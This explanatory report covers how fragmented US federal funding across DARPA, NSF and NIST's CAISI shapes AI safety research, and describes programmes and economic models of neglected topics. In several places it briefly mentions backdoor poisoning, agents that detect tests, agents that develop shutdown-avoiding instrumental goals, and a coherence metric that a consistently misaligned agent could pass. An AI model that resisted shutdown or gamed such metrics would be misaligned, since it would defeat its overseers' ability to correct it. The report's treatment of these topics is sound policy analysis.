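# How government funding split across many agencies shapes national AI safety research

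## How federal money reaches AI safety researchers

AI safety research aims to understand or reduce the harm that artificial intelligence systems can do. AI companies carry out much of it, and charities and governments pay for some of the rest. The United States has no single federal budget for AI safety, and the public money comes from agencies whose main work is something else. The Department of Defense wants AI that soldiers can rely on, the National Science Foundation (NSF) supports computer science along with most other academic fields, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) works on measurement and standards.

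American science in general is funded this way. The federal government has no central source of research and development (R&D) money, according to *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026), a report by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress. Agencies spend most of their R&D money on their own missions. When several agencies fund the same broad area from separate budgets, officials call it fragmentation, and successive administrations have responded with committees, shared strategies and joint budget tables. It is unclear whether these have changed what scientists study. They may mostly have relabeled money that agencies were already spending. It is also unclear what arrangement would fund research on questions about AI that experts think are important but that no agency needs answered.

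### Four kinds of safety research

The table below simplifies questions from *AI Forge* (2026), the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency's (DARPA's) guide to a new research programme. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, runs the programme with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), NIST's centre for testing AI models.

| Kind of research | Aim | An open question |
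|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend | How can developers make sure that a model still pursues the intended goal in a situation it never met in training? |
| Interpretability | Explain how a system arrives at its outputs | Which mechanisms inside a model cause a given decision, and how will they behave under stress? |
| Robustness | Keep a system working as intended under attack or in unfamiliar conditions | How can developers train on internet data when an attacker may have planted a few files that create a hidden backdoor? |
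| Evaluation | Test and measure what a system can do and how it behaves | How can testers predict an AI agent's behaviour at work if the agent can recognise a test? |

One failure can involve all four. Suppose an AI agent that orders a hospital's supplies starts cancelling orders to keep costs down. An alignment researcher would ask why it learned to put low costs ahead of keeping supplies in stock, and an interpretability researcher would look inside the model for the mechanism. If an outsider had caused the cancellations with a doctored invoice, it would be a robustness problem. An evaluation researcher would ask why no test had caught it.

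Searching federal budgets for the word "alignment" would miss most of the relevant work, because officials classify it under other terms. DARPA divides the work into interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, and puts the central problems of alignment under control. These include goal misspecification, where the training objective fails to capture what people wanted, and goal misgeneralisation, where something a model learned in training goes badly wrong in a new situation. Control also includes work on "sandboxes" that contain an agent whose goals nobody trusts. The last challenge under each heading is evaluation. Other government documents use the umbrella term "trustworthy AI", which also covers privacy and fairness.

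### From request to award

Money that DARPA pays a university team for interpretability research starts as part of a budget request. The Defense Department, including DARPA, drafts a budget, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the President's budget office, reviews and revises it. For fiscal year 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026, President Trump sent Congress an outline on May 2, 2025, and OMB released more detail four weeks later.

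DARPA's money comes from a "defense-wide" research account that it shares with the Missile Defense Agency and more than a dozen other bodies. According to CRS, the President requested $33.9 billion for the account, the House voted for $36.5 billion, a Senate committee proposed $33.1 billion, and the final law provided $35.2 billion. That law came on February 3, 2026, four months into the fiscal year, after a lapse in funding and then a stopgap law that held most programmes at the previous year's level.

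After Congress appropriates the money, OMB releases it in portions, a step called apportionment. DARPA then divides its share among programmes, publishes the problems it wants solved and invites proposals. It did this for AI Forge in June 2026, asking university teams to propose short, fast projects. The Defense Department has two years to commit research money, so DARPA could commit funds from the February law as late as September 2027.

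Research money can also fail to reach researchers after Congress has approved it. According to press reports cited by CRS, the administration used $8.0 billion of the previous year's defence research money to pay military personnel during the lapse in funding. CRS also mentions reports of terminated grants and frozen funds at research agencies.

NSF funding goes through the same stages, but the amounts can differ much more from one stage to the next. For fiscal 2026 Congress gave the agency $8.8 billion, 124% more than the President had requested. Congress rarely sets an amount for a single research topic in the law itself. Its direction on particular NSF programmes usually comes in the explanatory statement accompanying the bill, according to the House Science Committee's hearing briefing *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). NSF staff then issue a call for proposals, and panels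 of outside scientists review the submissions. An announcement that the government "is spending" some amount on AI safety may refer to the amount requested, appropriated or awarded, and these can differ widely.

### Why agencies rarely compete for the same dollar

Congress divides annual spending among twelve regular appropriations bills, and a separate subcommittee in each chamber writes each one. Nine of the bills provide most federal R&D money. The defence bill funds DARPA. The energy and water bill funds the Department of Energy, whose national laboratories do AI research on some of the world's fastest supercomputers. The commerce, justice and science bill funds NSF and NIST, which includes CAISI.

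Early in the process, the appropriations committees give each subcommittee a spending ceiling, and members then bargain over how to divide the money within it. If the defence subcommittee cuts a DARPA programme, it can spend the savings on aircraft or ships, but not on NSF. NSF competes for money with the other agencies in its own bill, including NASA and the Justice Department. The committees do make trade-offs between bills when they set the ceilings, but these involve billions of dollars, and a research topic worth a few million is too small to affect the result.

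The subcommittee whose bill funds both NSF and CAISI could in principle compare their safety research, but it votes on NSF's main research account and NIST's, each of which covers dozens of fields. According to CRS, Congress decides R&D funding agency by agency and programme by programme, and many budget lines mix research with other activities. For fiscal 2026 Congress passed eight of the nine research-heavy bills inside three large laws, but each bill remained a separate division with its own accounts.

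OMB sees every agency's request before Congress does, but its staff also mostly work on one group of agencies at a time. The fiscal 2027 request shows what can result. The administration asked for an extra $16 million for CAISI, which would bring its budget to $27 million, but $4.8 billion less for NSF than Congress had just provided, as the House Science Committee reports. NSF is the largest federal funder of university computer science. Whether AI safety research as a whole would gain or lose depends on how NSF would distribute its cut, which these figures don't show.

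The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, distinguishes between fragmentation, overlap and duplication. Fragmentation means that more than one agency, or more than one part of an agency, works in the same broad area of national need, and that there is room to improve how they do it. Overlap means that programmes have similar goals, activities or beneficiaries. Duplication, the narrowest term, means that two programmes do the same thing for the same people. Federal support for AI safety is fragmented because DARPA, NSF and CAISI all provide it. If two of them each ran a grant competition for university work on interpretability, the competitions would overlap, and if both paid one laboratory for the same experiment, that would be duplication.

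Fragmentation does not by itself imply waste. GAO accepts that some of it is useful, and the case for it is fairly strong in research, because a scientist turned down by one agency can try another. GAO's three terms, fragmentation, overlap and duplication, all describe areas where several agencies are active, so they do not cover questions that no agency funds.

### Who can give orders

OMB can strike a programme from an agency's budget request, and through apportionment it influences when the agency can spend the money Congress provides. But it cannot create an appropriation or move one from NSF to NIST on its own authority, and a 1974 law limits its ability to withhold money.

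The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Congress created in 1976 to advise the President, is much weaker. It has a budget of about $8 million and 33 posts, according to the House Science Committee, so it has almost no money to fund research. The committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) notes that the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 gave OSTP the job of coordinating federal AI research. The law did not give it authority over other agencies' budgets.

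The National Science and Technology Council is a cabinet-level body that President Clinton set up by executive order in 1993. The council's committees, under OSTP's direction, bring agency officials together to write strategies and compare plans. They can ask member agencies to report their spending or pay for a joint project, but the agencies decide whether to do so because they hold the appropriations. To ensure that an agency funds a topic, Congress can write a set-aside into law, which is money the agency may spend only on that topic.

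OSTP's best way to influence agencies is the memo on research priorities that its director and the head of OMB jointly sign each year. The memo usually comes out in August, while agencies are drafting their budgets, according to *White House Issues FY27 Science and Technology Priorities* (FABBS, 2025), a notice from a federation of behavioural science associations. The latest memo, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026), is dated July 21, 2026, and sets out priorities for fiscal 2028 that agencies are "to consider, as appropriate". Michael Kratsios directs OSTP and Russell Vought directs OMB, whose staff review agencies' budget requests. An agency that ignores the priorities therefore takes a risk in that review, although it breaks no rule.

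The memo's one firm order required every agency with at least $3 billion in R&D money to submit an action plan within 90 days, by October 19. The order covers how agencies fund science, such as through longer grants, quick small grants and prizes, but not which subjects they fund. As part of this, Kratsios and Vought want agencies to keep "gap maps", which compare the grants they make with the unsolved problems in their fields, and to use them to find the most important neglected problems. This could still matter a great deal for AI safety, because an agency that mapped AI honestly would have to list the alignment questions it does not fund.

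### How the White House announces priorities

Longer-term priorities appear in the National AI R&D Strategic Plan, which the National Science and Technology Council first published in 2016 and updated in 2019 and 2023. All three editions list the safety and security of AI systems as a main strategy, and the first also mentions long-term safety and "value-alignment". None of them provided funding. NSF asked the public for ideas for a new edition in April 2025, and in January 2026 the House Science Committee still described it as something the White House had recommended.

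The recommendation comes from *America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump White House released in July 2025. Most of the plan concerns faster innovation, data centres and exports. Two of the fifteen headings in its part on innovation deal with safety research, one with interpretability, control and robustness and the other with evaluations. *Noteworthy* (2025), an annotated copy of the plan from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reproduces the passage on interpretability. According to that passage, developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, so they struggle to predict what it will do, and that makes it hard to use in defence or wherever lives are at stake.

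Three recommendations follow in the passage:

- DARPA should launch a technology programme on interpretability, control and robustness with CAISI and NSF.
- The next strategic plan should give priority to fundamental advances in the same subjects.
- Defence, energy, homeland security and science agencies should organise a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for transparency and security flaws, among other things.

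AI Forge came from the first recommendation, and it shows that a sentence in a White House plan can become a programme in less than a year. DARPA quotes the recommendation in its guide and settled the research challenges after a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. The plan's justification also shaped the programme. The challenges are problems of military and intelligence users in particular, though DARPA presents them as problems that companies neglect because they offer no immediate commercial return.

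The plan as a whole has a more uneven record. *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by the Wilson Center, a Washington research institution, counted 103 recommendations. By late August 2026, agencies had completed seven and partly carried out 54. Using public records, the auditors could not verify any progress on 33 others. Agencies did best on recommendations that only required publishing a document, and worse on those that needed appropriations or sustained coordination between agencies, both of which most plans for shared safety research need.

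The emphasis of the annual memos can shift quickly. In *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities*, Vought and Kratsios (2025) included interpretability, controllability, steerability, adversarial robustness and better evaluation methods among their areas of emphasis for AI. Their 2026 memo, issued ten months later, names none of these as priorities. It is mainly about using AI to speed up other sciences, and they want agencies to favour AI work that industry is unlikely to do on its own.

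The White House then published its *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) in August. Its appendix of critical technologies lists twelve subfields of AI, including interpretability and control, and adversarial robustness and AI security, according to The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* (2026). The White House also told agencies to cover more of the cost of critical security needs where private investors have less reason to pay. A programme manager could use that instruction to defend a grant for alignment research, but a sceptical budget examiner could answer that AI companies are rich and already have good reason to make their products behave well. Neither document resolves this disagreement, so each agency has to decide for itself.

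### Three older programmes

The federal government has tried many times to coordinate research across agencies, and three of these efforts have long track records. The Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) program grew out of a 1991 law on high-performance computing and coordinates federal computing research. The US Global Change Research Program (USGCRP), which Congress established in 1990, coordinates research on climate and other global environmental changes. The National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) began under President Clinton in 2000 and covers research on materials at the scale of billionths of a metre.

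All three are interagency initiatives, so the member agencies pay for the research from their own budgets. Their coordinators have had to rely on persuasion, much as OSTP now does for AI. They have also published budget crosscuts, tables that add up what different agencies say they spend on one subject. With many years of these tables, readers can check whether money moved to a new priority or agencies relabelled existing spending. The NNI is the closest parallel, because its agencies had to decide how much to spend on the environmental, health and safety risks of the technology they were promoting. However, private companies lead AI research more than they ever led climate science, so a method that worked for the USGCRP might work less well for AI.

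## Why separate agencies can leave important questions unfunded

Separate agencies can leave a question unfunded because officials have to defend their agency's research budget to OMB and Congress, and the easiest defence is that the research serves the agency's mission. A DARPA manager can point to military AI that fails under attack. A study of why AI models pick up unintended goals is harder to defend, because hospitals, banks and other agencies would get most of the benefit. Economists call such findings a public good because once researchers publish them, anyone can use them without paying for the research.

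AI companies have a similar problem. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. The competing firms generally invested more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, while the provider could invest too little because it was not fully paid for the value its safety work created. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that companies probably do too little exploratory safety research, because it has high upfront costs and others share the benefits. This is the standard argument for public grants, and it assumes that the government acts as a single buyer for everyone. An agency with a narrow mission may underfund research that mostly benefits people outside that mission, much as a company would.

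### An illustration with three agencies

Suppose, in an invented example, that three agencies each have $20 million for AI research. Each has one topic at the centre of its mission. Research on a shared topic, such as how to tell whether a model is pursuing the goal its developers intended, would also benefit everyone.

If an agency spends x million dollars on its mission topic, the research is worth 60·ln(1 + x/10) to the public, in arbitrary units. If the three agencies together spend X million on the shared topic, the research is worth 120·ln(1 + X/10). Each extra million is worth less than the one before because researchers tend to take the best opportunities first, and the natural logarithm, ln, represents this decline. For the same money, research on the shared topic is worth twice as much as research on any one mission topic.

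Officials credit their agency with the full value of its mission topic but only a tenth of the value of the shared topic, because the rest goes to people their agency does not serve. They put each dollar where it brings their agency the most credit. That choice depends on marginal value, the rate at which a little more money adds value, which is 60/(10 + x) per million dollars for a mission topic and 120/(10 + X) for the shared topic.

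When an agency has put all $20 million into its mission topic, the marginal value of spending there is 60/30, or 2.0. The marginal value of spending on the shared topic, which nobody has funded, is 12. The agency counts only a tenth of that, 1.2, so it keeps its money in its mission topic. The other two agencies do the same, and the shared topic gets no funding even though spending there would be the most valuable.

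The total value is then 3 × 60·ln 3, or about 198. A planner who counted everyone's benefit would move money until the marginal value was the same for every topic. Each marginal value is 3.0 when each mission topic gets $10 million and the shared one gets $30 million. The total value rises to about 291, or 47% more from the same $60 million.

An agency starts to pay for the shared topic only when it credits more than a sixth of the value, because a sixth of 12 is 2.0. An agency that credits 15% therefore spends the same on the topic as one that credits nothing. Even if Congress doubled all three budgets, the shared topic would still get nothing, because the marginal value of a mission topic falls to 1.2 only when spending on it reaches $40 million.

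Sharing information would not move money to the shared topic unless it led officials to count more of the topic's value. Suppose officials from the three agencies meet every month and tell one another everything they fund. Each learns that the others spend nothing on the topic, but the figure of 1.2 is already based on that. If they learned that another agency had started funding it, they would have less reason to join in, because the first $10 million halves the topic's marginal value. The meetings might still stop two agencies from paying for the same experiment.

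The next table varies how much of the shared value the agencies credit.

| Share of the shared value credited | Spending on each mission topic ($ million) | Spending on the shared topic ($ million) | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth by each agency | 20 | 0 | 198 |
| Three tenths by one merged agency | 17.8 | 6.7 | 245 |
| A third by each agency | 17.3 | 8.2 | 252 |
| All of it by one agency, a tenth by the others | 3.3, 20 and 20 | 16.7 | 267 |
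| All of it by a central planner | 10 | 30 | 291 |

When each agency credits a third of the value, together they credit all of it, yet they spend only $8.2 million. Each ignores how its spending helps the other two while benefiting from theirs, which economists call free riding. The merged agency avoids this because it adds up the three tenths that its old parts credited separately. In this example, ending the fragmentation closes about half the gap in value between 198 and 291. The other half remains because the missions are narrow, and even the three together leave out most of the people who would benefit.

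### Diseases that belong to no institute

Something similar has happened in medicine. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, has 27 institutes and centres, for which Congress sets separate budgets. The National Cancer Institute handles most cancers specific to women, but fibroids, endometriosis and polycystic ovary syndrome are not a priority for any institute, according to a review requested by Congress, the National Academies' *A New Vision for Women's Health Research* (2025).

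NIH set up an Office of Research on Women's Health in 1990 to coordinate its institutes, but the office cannot order them to study anything. In 2023 it had about $77 million of NIH's $47.7 billion budget. The National Academies describe offices of this type as having too little money to support grants on their own. Their review committee found that women's health research fell from 9.7% of NIH grant funding in 2013 to 7.9% in 2023, although the overall budget grew.

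This roughly matches the model's prediction for coordination without money, but it is an imperfect test. The committee also blames a long history of excluding women from clinical trials, a shortage of specialists and bias in grant review. NIH also has a single director, who could have pressed the institutes harder. The comparison with AI is still useful because the women's health office had a clear mandate and three decades to carry it out.

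### The case for many funders

There is a strong case on the other side, much of it from work on defence. Richard Nelson was an economist at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) argued that the Air Force should often develop competing designs at the same time, and he published the analysis more widely in 1961. Scherer (2011) goes through Nelson's main example in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*.

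The Air Force wants a new fighter and does not know which design will work best. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40% chance that tests will show the design is good, in which case it needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise it needs another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the expected cost is $90 million and the expected time is 58 months. With two, the chance that at least one design is good rises to 64%, and the expected cost falls to $88 million and the expected time to 50.8 months. If each month of delay costs $1 million, three prototypes are best.

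Nelson thought parallel work made most sense when the advance was large, nobody knew which approach was best, and early tests were cheap compared with the whole project. Alignment research fits the first two conditions well, and much of it fits the third. Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of trying designs one after another. With up to three attempts in sequence, the expected cost drops to $80.4 million, but the work takes 65.7 months. Parallel research therefore mainly saves time, which is a good reason to fund it for anyone who thinks AI is improving faster than the methods for controlling it.

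The atomic bomb is the best-known success of pursuing several approaches at once. According to Scherer, American officials began with five ways of producing the nuclear material, each expected to cost about $100 million, and took four into production. Their ranking of the five changed several times between 1940 and 1943, so if they had chosen one early, they could easily have chosen wrong. But a single wartime project paid for all of them, just as the Air Force pays for every prototype in Nelson's example. Nelson's argument therefore supports having many approaches, but doesn't by itself show that they need separate funders.

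Engineers can build a reliable machine from unreliable parts by adding spares, and in 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau argued that governments could do the same with agencies. He wrote that small additions bring large gains, in a passage quoted in *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a post on the military procurement blog Acquisition Talk. Suppose each agency wrongly rejects half of the good proposals it receives. If three agencies make these mistakes independently, only one good proposal in eight is rejected by all three. Adding a fourth agency reduces that to one in sixteen.

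Landau also thought that an organisation with no overlap could not detect its own errors. The blog post *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (Acquisition Talk, 2021) quotes his advice to run rival strategies at the same time and keep them separate, so that managers can compare the results. The blog adds its own example of rocket launches, for which the Pentagon was paying more than $400 million on average before a competitor, SpaceX, showed that one could cost less than $100 million. A single alignment agency committed to the wrong theory could go on for years without such a comparison.

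Extra agencies help only if they fail for different reasons. *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* (Doran, 2011) gives the example of aircraft engines, which protect passengers because one can fail without the others. Separate organisations often share weaknesses. The political scientist Scott Sagan, in a passage reproduced by the website Farnam Street, warns that parts designed to be independent may turn out not to be. Federal research agencies, for example, all receive the same White House priorities memo, and interpretability dropped out of it in 2026. In the three-agency illustration, the agencies all turn down the shared topic for the same reason, so adding more agencies with equally narrow missions would not get it funded.

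Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, adds that agencies, unlike aircraft engines, adjust to one another. In Ting's model, several agencies can achieve less than one would because they free ride on each other's work. Extra agencies are most useful to a policymaker when none of them shares her goals, and less useful when even one has goals close to hers.

Doran traces much of the overlap between programmes to congressional committees that protect their territory by creating and keeping programmes. When he wrote, the government had more than a hundred programmes for surface transport and 82 for teacher quality. Congress had not planned this overlap as insurance against failure. A process like this is unlikely to put spare programmes where Landau would have wanted them, on hard questions with few constituents.

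### Different methods for one question

The philosopher Philip Kitcher worked out when a scientific community should divide its efforts. In one of his examples, chemists want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray images or build physical models by guesswork. They all agree that X-rays are more promising, so they all use them. If only model-building can succeed, they never find the answer.

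In the simplest version of the argument, Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) supposes that a method used by n scientists succeeds with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the method's chance of success with unlimited staff and k measures how quickly extra people help. To keep the algebra short, it also assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed. A community of N scientists should then use both methods whenever ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN, where p₁ is the larger of the two methods' values of p and p₂ is the smaller.

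In an illustrative case with 20 chemists, k is 0.1 and p is 60% for X-rays and 30% for models. The difference in the logarithms of p is 0.69, well below kN, which is 2. The best division is about 13 chemists on X-rays and seven on models. It raises the chance of finding the structure from 52%, with all 20 on X-rays, to 59%, even though seven chemists are using the method everyone considers worse.

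Ambition can divide chemists between methods in close to the best way without a planner. If the discoverer wins a prize, each chemist's chance of winning falls as the popular method gets crowded, so some will try the other one. But when a method needs a critical mass of people, one chemist who switches alone achieves too little, and a large community can get stuck. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors can solve this by moving their whole group at once. A research agency can do it on a larger scale by starting a programme on a method that other funders have dropped. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, likewise argues that the division of scientific work depends on institutions as well as on an invisible hand.

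All of Kitcher's chemists want the same answer, though, and the Air Force in Nelson's example knows that it wants a fighter. Kitcher mentions the problem of dividing scientists between fields only at the end of his paper and leaves it open. Having many funders helps when they back different approaches to a question they all value. If DARPA, NSF and CAISI all wanted to know how to detect a deceptive model, it would be a mistake to make them agree on a method. But three budgets would be no better than one if none of the agencies valued the answer.

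### How far the assumptions hold

The three-agency illustration's most doubtful assumption is that every agency counts only what serves a practical mission. NSF exists to support science itself, so it could count the full value of an important alignment question. In the table, one agency that does this spends $16.7 million of its $20 million on the shared topic, which closes about three quarters of the gap in value even though the other two agencies contribute nothing.

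But an agency with a broad mission may still not fund unusual questions. Its staff rely heavily on outside reviewers and on what scientists choose to propose. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, measured how ambitious NIH grants were in four ways, including whether the scientists had moved away from their earlier work. On all four measures, riskier grants were renewed at markedly lower rates, and the penalty was larger for new investigators. Funding agencies usually average reviewers' scores, and Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, point out that novel ideas are less likely to score well with every reviewer. Both findings come from biomedicine, and computer science may differ. Still, they suggest that a curiosity-driven funder will undervalue new questions.

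Some funders deliberately look for gaps, and information does matter to them. Kyle, Ridley and Zhang (2018), in *Strategic Interaction among Governments in the Provision of a Global Public Good*, studied spending by governments and foundations on 15 infectious and parasitic diseases from 2007 to 2014. Funders often raise spending on a disease together because it has become more urgent, which makes it hard to see how they react to one another. To isolate those reactions, the researchers used changes in the membership of congressional appropriations committees, which shift American spending for reasons unrelated to other countries' plans.

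Researchers found that when the United States spent 10% more on a disease, another funder typically spent 2% to 3% less on it the following year. An extra American dollar therefore added only 70 to 80 cents worldwide. The data cannot show whether the other funders were free riding or sensibly moving their money elsewhere. An officer of the Burroughs Wellcome Fund, a medical charity, says in the researchers' summary for the economics site VoxEU that the fund avoids areas the government already covers so that it can help underserved ones. A list of unfunded alignment questions would be useful to such a funder.

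Government agencies were less flexible. Kyle and colleagues found that they rarely started funding work on a disease they hadn't funded before when American spending on it fell. Most of these agencies belonged to different governments, and agencies in Washington might respond to one another more readily. But the result gives little reason to expect another agency to step in when a question loses its only funder.

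An agency also has to find people willing to do the research, which the illustration leaves out. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied NIH calls for proposals on chosen topics and found that it took a substantial amount of money to move scientists even slightly away from their usual subjects. A chart that the American Economic Association published from the study shows that similarity to a scientist's earlier work influenced whether they pursued a call much more than the size of the funding did. Myers also found that more productive scientists pursued these grants, a benefit that may outweigh the extra cost.

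High starting costs make it harder for an agency to go first. Suppose the first $10 million spent on the shared topic paid only for training and recruitment and produced no findings. Agencies that credited a third of the topic's value were willing to contribute without this starting cost, but with it they would no longer start alone.

Research for one mission often helps elsewhere, which makes the gap smaller. For example, a DARPA project on hidden backdoors could also protect a bank. If every dollar of mission research in the illustration did as much for the shared topic as ten cents spent on it directly, the topic would get the equivalent of $6 million. The total value would rise from 198 to 254 without anyone deciding to fund the topic. Work by companies and charities fills part of the gap in the same way. But such spillovers probably help most with problems in today's products and weapons,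 and less with questions about systems more capable than any that agencies now use.

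## Which safety questions public money now covers

US agencies have programmes for robustness, interpretability and capability evaluation, most of them run by the military. They offer less support for research on AI systems that might deceive their testers or know more than their supervisors. None of the five programmes in the first table below has alignment theory as its main aim, although NSF's general computing grants may fund some work in this area.

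### The current programmes

DARPA has four programmes that bear directly on AI safety. The oldest is Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ), which it works on with NIST. According to DARPA's *AIQ*, testers mostly give AI systems quizzes like those for people, and there is no reason to expect the same answer to a reworded question. DARPA wants mathematical guarantees of when a capability will and will not appear. The work has two 18-month phases, and proposals were due in August 2024, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Researchers ask industry for ways to guarantee the performance and accuracy*. The software company Kitware leads the testing under a $3.7 million contract, according to its *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025).

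A second programme pays for a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, covers autonomous ground and air systems. Researchers have shown that they can corrupt a model's training data, fool a vision system with a physical patch or steal a model, but according to the call, only in simulations or well-controlled trials. The military therefore does not know how dangerous such attacks would be in battle.

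The third programme concerns automated reasoning, in which software derives conclusions by explicit logical rules. AI companies usually add it to a language model as an extra part. DARPA's *CLARA* describes the resulting safeguards as weak, and the agency wants researchers to build the two together from the start. An award can total at most $2 million, including anything the recipient contributes, according to SamSearch's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (2026), which repeats the official notice.

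The newest programme comes closest to alignment research. DARPA's *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026) asks for large teams of AI agents that can complete long missions without a central controller. In one suggested design, an agent that receives a mission bids for the part it can do and broadcasts the rest to the others. If an agent fails, the team re-auctions only that agent's task. DARPA wants to go from 500 agents in the first phase to 100,000 in the third, with about ten messages per agent throughout.

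The team also has to keep working when agents develop "instrumental goals" at odds with the mission. An instrumental goal is a means to something else, such as avoiding shutdown in order to finish a task. To keep agents in their roles, researchers could give a model the same question with and without an assigned role and record how its internal activity differs. They could then add that difference to the model's activity while the agent works. With closed commercial models, they would have to use other methods, such as editing the agent's memory or giving it incentives to behave. By the third phase, an agent should keep its role for 10,000 steps while attackers feed it misleading information.

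One of the measures DARPA suggests for this shows how an agent can stay in role and still be misaligned. An agent's average squared error is the square of its bias, the error it makes consistently, plus its variance, the scatter between attempts. DARPA proposes measuring incoherence as the ratio of variance to total error. Suppose one agent has a bias of 0.5 and a variance of 4, and another has a bias of 2 and a variance of 0.25. Both have a total error of 4.25, but the first has an incoherence of 94% and the second only 6%. The second agent scores much better because it makes nearly the same mistake every time, and an agent that had learned the wrong goal would score well for the same reason. Researchers would need a separate check against the intended goal, and DARPA asks applicants how an agent would detect that it had diverged from its mission.

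The fifth programme is AI Forge, which DARPA runs with NSF and CAISI. The table compares all five with NSF's ordinary computing grants.

| Programme | Purpose | Amount | Dates | Who chooses | Who may apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIQ | Guarantee what an AI system can and cannot do | One contract of $3.7 million; no total found | Proposals due August 2024; 36 months | DARPA | Open call |
| SABER | Attack military AI to find its weaknesses | No total found | Call from fiscal 2025 | DARPA | Open call |
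| CLARA | Combine learned models with automated reasoning | Up to $2 million per award | Proposals due April 2026 | DARPA | Open call |
| DICE | Coordinate and control large teams of AI agents | Several awards; no total found | Proposals due August 2026; 36 months | DARPA | Open call |
| AI Forge | Interpretability, control, robustness and assurance | Up to $1.5 million per project in the first round | 12-month projects; a new round about every six months | A governing council | US universities and military academies |
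| NSF computing grants | Whatever researchers propose | Varies | Continuing | NSF, after outside review | Mainly universities |

Companies and universities usually compete with one another in DARPA's open calls. We have not checked programmes at the Department of Energy, NIH, the Department of Homeland Security or IARPA, the intelligence services' research agency, and any of them could fill a gap. NITRD's budget supplement for fiscal 2026 even lists the Federal Railroad Administration among its agencies.

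Choosing what to include in such a table takes judgment. DARPA's *MATHBAC* also studies groups of AI agents, but it is left out because it aims to make them better at scientific discovery. An official who wanted to report a larger safety budget could add it without lying outright. A stricter official could remove DICE, since DARPA mainly wants that program's agent teams to win battles.

### What NSF's ordinary grants paid for

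NSF has had a programme with safety in its name, which took its last proposals in January 2024, according to NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*. NSF says the programme's first awards, which it made with two philanthropic partners, totalled $10.9 million. But most of NSF's money for safety has probably gone through general competitions, in which researchers choose their own topics.

The evidence for this is a few years old. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* estimated how much of NSF's AI money went to trustworthy AI in fiscal years 2018 to 2022. Its analysts searched the awards of NSF's computing directorate for terms such as "machine learning" and "computer vision" and found about 1,000 grants a year. They drew 100 at random from each year and sorted these 500 by hand, using the titles and abstracts. They set aside grants that were not about AI and assigned each of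 the others a main purpose: making AI more capable, applying it in another field, or advancing one of four kinds of trustworthy AI.

The analysts found that 10% to 15% of AI funding went mainly to trustworthy AI each year, with no clear trend. The share was about 18% when they included grants for which trustworthy AI was only a secondary aim. Robustness received about 6%, and interpretability and fairness about 2% each. Only privacy's share grew noticeably, from under 1% in 2018 to 5% or 6% in 2022, and the analysts could not tell why.

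The same analysts estimated that NSF spent about $20 million a year on dedicated programmes for trustworthy AI, out of nearly $800 million for AI research. If 10% to 15% of the $800 million went to trustworthy AI, that would be $80 million to $120 million, or four to six times what the dedicated programmes spent. A search limited to programmes with safety in their names would then miss most of this funding.

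The Federation of American Scientists warns that these figures are rough. The smaller shares rest on very few grants. If 60 of the 100 grants sampled from each year were about AI, a 2% share would be about six grants in five years, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 4%. Spending on interpretability could have doubled over the period without the sample showing it. The true interval is wider because the analysts measured shares of money, and one large grant can outweigh several small ones.

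The search terms did not include "deep learning" or "neural network", so the search would have missed abstracts that used only those terms. University computing clusters counted as capabilities work, even if safety researchers also used them. The biggest drawback for AI safety is that robustness and safety shared one category, so alignment research has no figure of its own. That category would have included both a project on making a model recognise road signs in fog and one on detecting a model's hidden goals. The newest grants in the sample date from September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

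Anyone who repeats the count will need different search terms. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", and that some still use the old term. The AI Forge website already gives CAISI's name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. A count that treats the two terms as separate fields could wrongly show a sharp fall in AI research in late 2026 and the rapid growth of a new field.

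### Who receives federal AI grants

In *Spurring Science*, Schoeberl and Dohmen (2023) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) analyzed a commercial database of 235,692 competitive grants from 45 agencies, with start dates between January 2017 and May 2023. They found 19,459 AI grants, including about 8,800 from NSF, 2,300 from the Navy and 2,000 from NIH. AI accounted for 28% of the Navy's grants and 13% of NSF's.

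NSF made nearly half of the government's AI grants, and its reviewers strongly influence which questions academics can study. Officials talked about AI increasingly often during these years, but AI's share of all federal grants stayed at 8% or 9%.

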